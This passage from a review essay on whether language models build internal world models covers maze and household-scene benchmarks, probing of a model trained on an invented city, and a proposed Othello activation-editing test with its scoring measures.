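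Each maze came in two text formats. The adjacency list gives every pair of connected cells, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The "visual" grid uses one character for walls and another for open paths. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows the percentage of five-by-five mazes they solved without worked examples.

| Model | List, direct | Grid, direct | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
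|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |

When it reasoned step by step, Gemini solved 86%, 78% and 80% of mazes at the three smallest sizes from lists, but only 34%, 28% and 16% from grids. With 50 mazes per size, this gap is far too large to be chance. (The paper's abstract gives the range for lists as 80% to 86%, which leaves out the 78%.)

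But when it answered directly, Gemini did better on grids than on lists, and GPT-5-mini did about equally well on both. The two models' grid scores were within eight percentage points of each other at every size, with every prompt. Those scores may have depended more on some feature of the grid task, such as a fixed share of easy mazes, than on how either model reasoned.

The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference path, even though many of the mazes have loops and more than one workable route. This may have lowered all the scores, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the formats, because both used the same mazes.

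A list of connections already gives the model a full map of the maze, so a high score on lists is not strong evidence of an internal one. The model can solve the maze by looking up the neighbours of one cell after another. When asked which of two points was closer, Gemini wrote out such a search, visiting the cells one step away, then two steps away, and so on. When the maze is given as a grid, the model first has to work out which cells are neighbours, and the cell directly below another appears much later in the text.

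The researchers also asked each model the same distance question twice in one prompt, with other questions in between. Gemini and GPT-5-mini recalculated the answer, but Claude referred back to its earlier analysis and DeepSeek gave a much shorter answer the second time. The paper concludes that models treat spatial questions as independent instead of building up knowledge of the maze. Claude's and DeepSeek's answers count against this, and a model that recalculates may still remember the result, since people also repeat calculations to check their work.

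### Why sensitivity to format is ambiguous

If a model has an accurate map of a maze, it should find the same path however the prompt presents the maze. A rule that works only on lists would fail on grids, so a large gap between formats is some evidence for heuristics. But a model has to turn the prompt into a map before it can use one, and it may fail at that earlier step. As a rough approximation,

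P(correct path) = P(reads the maze correctly) × P(finds the path in a maze it has read correctly).

Suppose a model reads 95% of mazes correctly when they are written as lists but only 38% when they are written as grids, and finds the path in 90% of the mazes it reads correctly. It will solve about 86% of the mazes from lists and 34% from grids, even though it has the same kind of map and the same planning ability in both cases. Those are Gemini's scores on the smallest mazes. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is purely behavioural and that models may encode the maze without using it consistently.

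### Household scenes in eight languages

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models on MentalMap, a benchmark of 100 simulated homes, each described in text in eight languages. The easiest questions ask for facts from the description, such as where an object is. Harder ones ask for directions from another viewpoint or for the state of the home after a series of events. At the last level, the model writes out the scene as a graph of objects and their containers.

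The table gives the English scores for five of the models and for a small group of people. The other eight were small and mid-sized open models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Released | Viewpoint | After events | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 32% | 52% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 21% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 29% | 71% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 26% | 57% | 71% |
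| Qwen3.5-Flash | 2026 | 14% | 65% | 76% |
| People | – | 0% | 42% | not tested |

Wherever a model scored above 40% on the simplest facts, its viewpoint score in the same language was less than half as high. Difficulty with ordinary prose does not seem to be the cause, because replacing the sentences with structured text raised GPT-4o's viewpoint score only from 32% to 34%.

Scene graphs record which object is in or on which, so a model can write a perfect one without knowing any directions or distances. GPT-4o's high score for them is therefore weak evidence that it had a map and could not use it. The viewpoint scores are also hard to interpret. On a set of yes-or-no questions about rotation, four of the 13 models scored below 5% in English, much worse than random guessing, so they may have had trouble with the answer format. Instructions to reason first raised DeepSeek's English viewpoint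 score from 10% to 43% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, by 16 percentage points.

The human results make it even harder to conclude that the models lack a map. Pan and colleagues recruited at least three native speakers of each language, who answered without taking notes. They got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language. People can form maps of rooms, so failing these questions does not show that someone lacks one.

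Pan and colleagues suggest that text descriptions overload working memory. That is plausible for people, but a transformer can attend to the whole description at every step, so the models may fail for a different reason. The human sample was small, and skipped questions counted as wrong, so some of the zeros may come from people giving up.

### Learning a city from distances and bearings

When researchers train a model on a new place, they know exactly what information the model received about it. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model from 2024. They invented a city 100 kilometres across, with 1,024 named places, and trained the model on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but never a place's coordinates.

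There are about 524,000 pairs of places. After training on 80% of them, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With only 40% of the pairs, the error was still just 2.63%. A memorised list of pairs would not contain the missing distances, but a map determines all of them. If place i has coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ), its distance from place j is

dᵢⱼ = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²),

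so 2,048 coordinates are enough to answer every question about distance.

The activations contained such coordinates. A nonlinear probe trained on 90% of the places located the rest with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres before the model's new training. Distances between the places' activations also closely followed the distances between those places in the city. Xia and colleagues did not analyse how the model uses this layout, but its accuracy on unseen pairs would be hard to explain if it had nothing equivalent to a map.

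They then trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes. For 200 of the places, the training data included routes to and from other places but no routes between any two of the 200. The model gave the exact shortest route for 84% of these missing pairs.

In another version, none of the training routes included the 200 places. The model never gave an exact shortest route between them, but its routes pointed in almost the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had not first learned the layout scored 0.10. Learning the layout evidently helped with the new task. The goal compass in the Manhattan networks similarly gave the right general direction, but not all the streets.

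The model performed poorly after detours. When Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that it had predicted correctly and changed the road at one step, its next choice of road was right only 12% of the time. This resembles the failure of the Manhattan networks trained on shortest paths, and the location probe's results suggest a possible reason. During a route, the probe's estimate of the model's position was wrong by three kilometres on average. The roads are one kilometre apart, so this error, though small on a map of the whole city, is large enough to confuse one road with another.

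This experiment shows that a general-purpose model can learn an accurate layout from fragments of text, but not that such models do so in ordinary training, where descriptions are sparse and sometimes wrong. Xia and colleagues report that their model lost its general language abilities in the process, which left it more like a single-domain network than a chatbot.

### Having a map and using it

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models had difficulty using new meanings from a prompt even when their activations encoded those meanings. The best closed reasoning models of the time were also unreliable on a task that required using a new pattern from the prompt.

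Matsutani and colleagues used a version of that task, with a random walk over a grid of fruits. After the walk, the model is given a few pairs of fruits as examples of the move it should make. The researchers chose a two-step move because a model could find a neighbour one step away by copying it from the walk. They tested nine models from seven families, including Llama 3 from 2024, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 from 2025, and Gemma 4 from 2026.

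The probe turned each fruit's activations into a point and predicted that two fruits were neighbours if their points were close together. Worked examples in the prompt improved the models' answers, but even 32 of them did not improve the probe's accuracy. Probes trained on prompts with examples could not read the layout from prompts without them, so the examples seem to have moved the layout to different directions in the activations. Attention in the middle and later layers also shifted toward the walk and away from the pairs that defined the task.

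Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of an existing map only partly explains the better answers. The examples may also have taught the models shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the possible answers.

A language model that fails a spatial test may therefore have a map it didn't use, but this may not explain every failure. In the maze study, three worked examples raised Gemini's direct score on five-by-five lists from 8% to 32%, but its score on grids was 34% without examples and 32% with them. If Gemini had an accurate map of those grids, a few examples were not enough to make it use it.

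## Tests that could separate a map from heuristics

An accurate map and a good set of heuristics predict the same behaviour in most familiar situations, so a useful test makes a change for which they predict different behaviour. The table lists five such changes and, for each, the confound most likely to mislead.

| What changes | An accurate map predicts | Action-linked rules predict | What could mislead |
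|---|---|---|---|
| Two histories allow the same next moves but different later ones | The network keeps the two states apart | The network confuses them, or separates them less well | The lists of moves differ, so the network may tell them apart without a map |
| An edit alters one part of the decoded state, and researchers follow it for several moves | Later moves fit the altered state | At most the next move changes | The network may reread the original moves and undo the edit |
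| The input states that a street has closed or a rule has changed | Routes or moves fit the change, even if it is new | The usual routes or moves continue, except after changes that training covered | The network may not understand the statement |
| A few examples teach a new task | Answers depend on the state | Answers depend on what the next action needs | Fine-tuning may find an easier pattern |
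| Training leaves out some combinations of object and place | Performance carries over to them | Performance drops on them | The combinations may not be new in the network's own code |

The predictions for action-linked rules assume that a network keeps only the information it needs to choose its next action, or that its rules depend on the particular histories in its training data. Othello-GPT seems to compute the whole board with local rules, so a similar network could pass several of these tests.

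### Squares that do not affect the next move

In Othello, two different states can have the same legal next moves after a single turn. Whether Black opens with d3 or c4, White can reply c3, c5 or e3. If White plays c3, Black can then play b3 or c4 if the game began with d3, but c2 or d3 if it began with c4.

Vafa and colleagues ran their inductive bias probe on Othello and found signs that networks confuse such states. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, looked for the same weakness in the activations. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and compared probes for squares that affect the legal next moves with probes for squares that don't. The probes were more accurate for the relevant squares in every layer, and the gap tended to grow with depth, but accuracy for the irrelevant squares was still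 better than chance.

To find out why a network learns squares it doesn't need yet, the researchers repeated the training run and split each update into three parts. One part came from the error on the next move, and another from errors on later moves, where the network can use what it stored earlier. The third arose because a transformer uses the same parameters at every move, so a calculation that helps in one position also runs in positions where it doesn't. For squares the network didn't need yet, the influence of the next-move part was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74). The intervals for the other two parts were positive, at 0.55 to 3.05 for later moves and 2.93 to 9.91 for shared calculations.

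A network may represent a square that is irrelevant to the next move because it will use the square later, or only because a shared calculation happens to produce that representation. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a probe, but they might by editing the representation and following the effects beyond the next move.

### Two Othello boards that differ by one disc

Earlier experiments covered parts of such a test. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board but scored only the next move, and Yuan and Søgaard asked language models for two consecutive moves without editing anything. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that makes an edit that shouldn't affect the next move and then checks whether it affects later ones.

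The design needs two boards with identical legal moves. These two games contain the same six moves in a different order:

- **Game A:** d3, e3, f2, e2, f3, g4
- **Game B:** d3, e3, f3, e2, f2, g4

It is Black's turn after both games. Black has discs on d3, d4, d5, e3 and f2, and White has discs on e2, e5, f3 and g4. The only difference is the disc on e4, which is black in game A and white in game B. Black has the same nine legal moves on both boards (d2, e1, e6, f1, f4, f5, f6, g2 and g3), so the color of e4 doesn't affect what Black can play next, though it can affect White's reply.

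| Black's move | Replies open to White on both boards | Extra replies in game B |
|---|---|---|
| d2 | c3, c5, c6, d1, e1, f1 | c2, c4 |
| e1 | c3, c5, c6, d1, f1 | c2, c4 |
| f1 | c3, c5, c6, d1, e1 | c2, c4 |
| g3 | c3, c4, c5, g2 | c2, c6 |
| f6 | c3, c4, c6, e6, f1, g2 | c2 |
| e6, f4, f5 or g2 | all legal replies | none |

The moves in the last row are a control. Each one traps the white disc on e4 in game B and turns it black, which makes the two boards identical. Editing e4 should therefore change White's replies after d2 but not after e6.

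Researchers would run the network on game A and edit its activations at the last move, g4. Since Black is to move, the edit has to change e4 from "mine" to "yours":

h′ = h + α(w_yours − w_mine),

where h is the list of activations, w_yours and w_mine are the directions that a linear probe associates with those two contents of e4, and α sets the size of the edit. They would then add each of Black's nine moves in turn and record the network's probabilities for White's reply. The opposite edit to game B should make the extra replies disappear.

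### Scoring the edit

For each reply that should change, let p_A and p_B be its probabilities after the unedited games, and p_E its probability after the edited game A. The score is

S = (p_E − p_A) / (p_B − p_A).

S is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if the edited game A behaves like game B. After Black plays d2, for example, an ideal network trained on random games would give c2 a probability of 0 in game A and 1/8 in game B, where White has eight legal replies. If the edit raises the probability of c2 to 0.11, S is 0.88. The probability of each of the six replies that are legal in both games should fall from 1/6 to 1/8.

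Where the edit should change nothing, a second measure adds up the unwanted changes over all moves r:

D = ½ Σ |p_E(r) − p_A(r)|.

This is the share of the total probability that has shifted from some moves to others. The next table uses invented numbers to show how results averaged over many pairs of boards might look.

| Measure (all values invented) | Favours a map | Favours next-move rules | Suggests a faulty edit |
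|---|---|---|---|
| D for Black's next move | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| S for White's replies that should change | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| D for White's replies once the boards are identical | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

In the last column, the edit produces the expected new replies but also changes White's replies when e4 should no longer matter. The edit may directly make moves such as c2 more likely instead of changing a disc that the network uses.

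S could also be low because the network rereads the list of moves. The list still describes game A, so after Black's next move the network can use it to work out the state of e4 again. A network with an accurate map might do this as readily as one with local rules. To check, researchers could copy all the activations at g4 from game B into game A. If copying them changes White's replies but editing e4 does not, the network carries the difference forward in a different form from the one the probe found. If neither changes the replies, the network probably recomputes the board from the moves, and an edit at g4 cannot test its map.

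A high S would show that the network keeps information about a disc before it needs it and uses it later, but not that the network works out the board by a general rule.

### Changed rules and closed streets

Vafa and colleagues tested detours in Manhattan, but they did not tell their networks which streets were closed. The networks had no token for a closure, so researchers would first have to train them on routes that begin by naming a closed street. The researchers could then name streets that had always been open in training. A network with an accurate map should route around those streets and leave its other routes unchanged. If it avoids the closed street but then fails to produce a valid route to the destination, it has processed the closure correctly and the fault probably lies in its map.

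In the closest experiment on Othello, *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with variants. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, and in another, it removes the trapped discs. Edits based on a probe for ordinary Othello changed the network's predictions in these variants nearly as well as edits based on the variant's own probe. They also found a mechanism in the middle layers that tracked which game was being played. By steering it, they could change which rules the network applied to an opening legal in both games.

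This suggests that a network can keep its representation of the board partly separate from the rules, which it would need to do to follow a changed rule. But the network had trained on 20 million games of each kind, and nothing in the input stated the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could apply a rule it hadn't trained on.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how well general language models learn the rules of 43 small grid worlds by exploring them. A model or a person then has to fill in hidden frames, detect changes or plan in an altered version of the world. The 517 human participants outperformed five leading reasoning models of the time in every world and on every type of task. People also used a larger share of their actions to reset the worlds, so the models may have explored badly rather than failed to represent what they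 saw. The scores are based only on behaviour, so they can't separate these explanations.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) includes questions about the effects of interventions in simulated worlds with several agents. For comparison, it gives one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, a manual containing the simulator's rules and regularities from 447 other worlds. A model that fails without the manual but succeeds with it can probably apply the rules but didn't know them.

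*World Agent* (2026) tests whether language models can keep a world's state consistent as events change it. All eight models scored steadily lower as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. One would expect this decline if the models relied on that structure instead of a map of their own, but removing it also makes the task harder for a system that has a map.

### New tasks and new combinations

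Games A and B could also test how a network learns from a few examples. In game A Black has six discs and White has four, while in game B each player has five. Researchers could fine-tune the network on a small set of other boards, labelled by whether Black has more discs, and then test it on A and B. A network that sorts boards by their legal moves would tend to give the same answer for both. But a network with an accurate map might also answer wrongly if it learned an easier pattern that fit the examples. Researchers could check whether the examples were sufficient by training a second learner on them with the true boards as input.

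Which combinations of object and place to withhold from training depends on how the network represents the world. Suppose researchers remove every training game in which Black ever holds the corner a1, then test positions in which Black does. Othello-GPT could pass without transferring anything from other squares, because it encodes discs as "mine" or "yours". A white disc on a1 is "mine" when White is to move and "yours" when Black is, so training would already have included both on that square. The four central squares avoid this problem because they are never empty.

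No published study seems to have withheld such combinations from a language model's training. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) found a related failure in models that handle images, which tended to judge blue objects as moving faster than green ones. This is evidence that colour affects their answers about speed, but they may still have separate codes for colour and speed, because a model could read both correctly and still have learned to associate them.

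### How a set of rules can pass every test

A behavioural test compares outputs with the right answers on a finite number of cases, and some set of rules can always reproduce those answers. If a network's rules fail in one position out of 10,000, the chance that a test of 1,000 random positions finds no failure is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A larger test helps only with the kinds of position it contains.

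Balogh and Jelasity therefore search for positions that cause failures. They trained 24 networks on chess games, using six sets of games and four training methods, and played against each one from 1,000 openings. One of the networks had learned from 10 million random games. On ordinary test games, networks trained on this much data or more chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The share of games in which this network eventually made an illegal move depended greatly on its opponent:

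| How the opponent chose its legal moves | Games with an illegal move by the network |
|---|---|
| The network's own most probable legal move | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To maximise the network's probability for an illegal reply | 97% |

All 24 networks made illegal moves. One trained on 16 million human games at first seemed much more reliable, failing about 39% of the time against the strongest opponent. After random openings of 30 moves by each player, it failed 86% of the time. It had seemed more reliable because its games tended to stay close to those in its training data.

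A search that finds no failures cannot prove that a network has a map. Researchers also need evidence that the network generalises to kinds of cases left out of training, such as games with a new starting position. Success on a random selection of unseen games is much weaker evidence, because the same heuristics that work on the training games may also work on those.

A network's size can also rule out some explanations. If a network gives every distance in a city correctly but is too small to store them all in a table, it must use something more compact. The network that Xia and colleagues trained on an invented city was too large for this argument, so the evidence that it had a map came from its accuracy on pairs of places it had not seen in training.

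Researchers can also look for single components that cover many cases. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find such components in a chess network. One of them detected moves that block a diagonal check anywhere on the board. A network that relied only on rules for particular squares would need many separate features to do the same. But finding many separate features would not show that a network lacks a general rule, because a shallow network may need many copies of one.

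Li and colleagues distinguish a causal world model, which affects some aspect of the output, from a causally complete one, which determines the output by itself. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are evidence of a causal model. To test for completeness, researchers could hold the decoded board fixed and replace everything else in the activations with values from other games. If the board were causally complete, the predicted moves would not change.

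### Passing without a map and failing with one

A probe can find a map that is in the input data even if the network hasn't built one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem by Floris Takens. If a system has n variables and changes smoothly by fixed rules, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one suitable quantity are usually enough to reconstruct its whole state. A network that only stored its recent inputs could therefore seem to contain a detailed model of the system. Running the same kind of probe on the inputs, or on a network with random parameters, would expose this.

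An edit of the wrong strength can produce false evidence for a map or miss a real one. A very strong edit can force the expected moves without working through the map, or push the activations so far outside their normal range that even a network with a good map fails. Chawla and colleagues changed all eight layers at once and warn that this may be stronger than necessary. In the Othello design, game B's activations help set the right strength because they come from a real game with the desired board. A weak edit may also fail, because later layers can restore what it changed. To remove a decoded layout, Matsutani and colleagues had to repeatedly erase it and train a new probe on what remained.

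A network may also hold an accurate state and not use it, as seems to have happened with the grids of fruits when prompts contained no worked examples. The chess networks may be another case. When Balogh and Jelasity chose moves to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, the networks trained on the most games still made illegal moves. Fewer than 20% of those moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so the board was usually accurate enough to rule out the move the network chose. They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their networks. But they read the board only from the last layer, and the networks might have used it in earlier layers to choose their moves.

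Another failure in the same study may have little to do with how the networks represent the board. Many of them suddenly became unreliable when games passed 150 moves, the limit in training. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the game's length. But networks of this design learn a separate code for each position in the sequence, and the codes for later positions would have had no training, so even a network that represented the board perfectly could fail there.

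Researchers can also probe for the wrong variables. Linear probes for black and white missed most of what probes for "mine" and "yours" later found in the same network. Sparse autoencoders reduce this risk because they find features without labels, but researchers still have to interpret the features. Karvonen and colleagues scored their autoencoders against board properties they had chosen themselves, and they acknowledge that the scores depend on their preconceptions.

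A network with a map can still fail in many ways, so a pass should count for more than a failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of networks with an accurate map would pass the e4 test, as would 5% of those without one. A pass would multiply the odds of a map by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while a failure would multiply them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.
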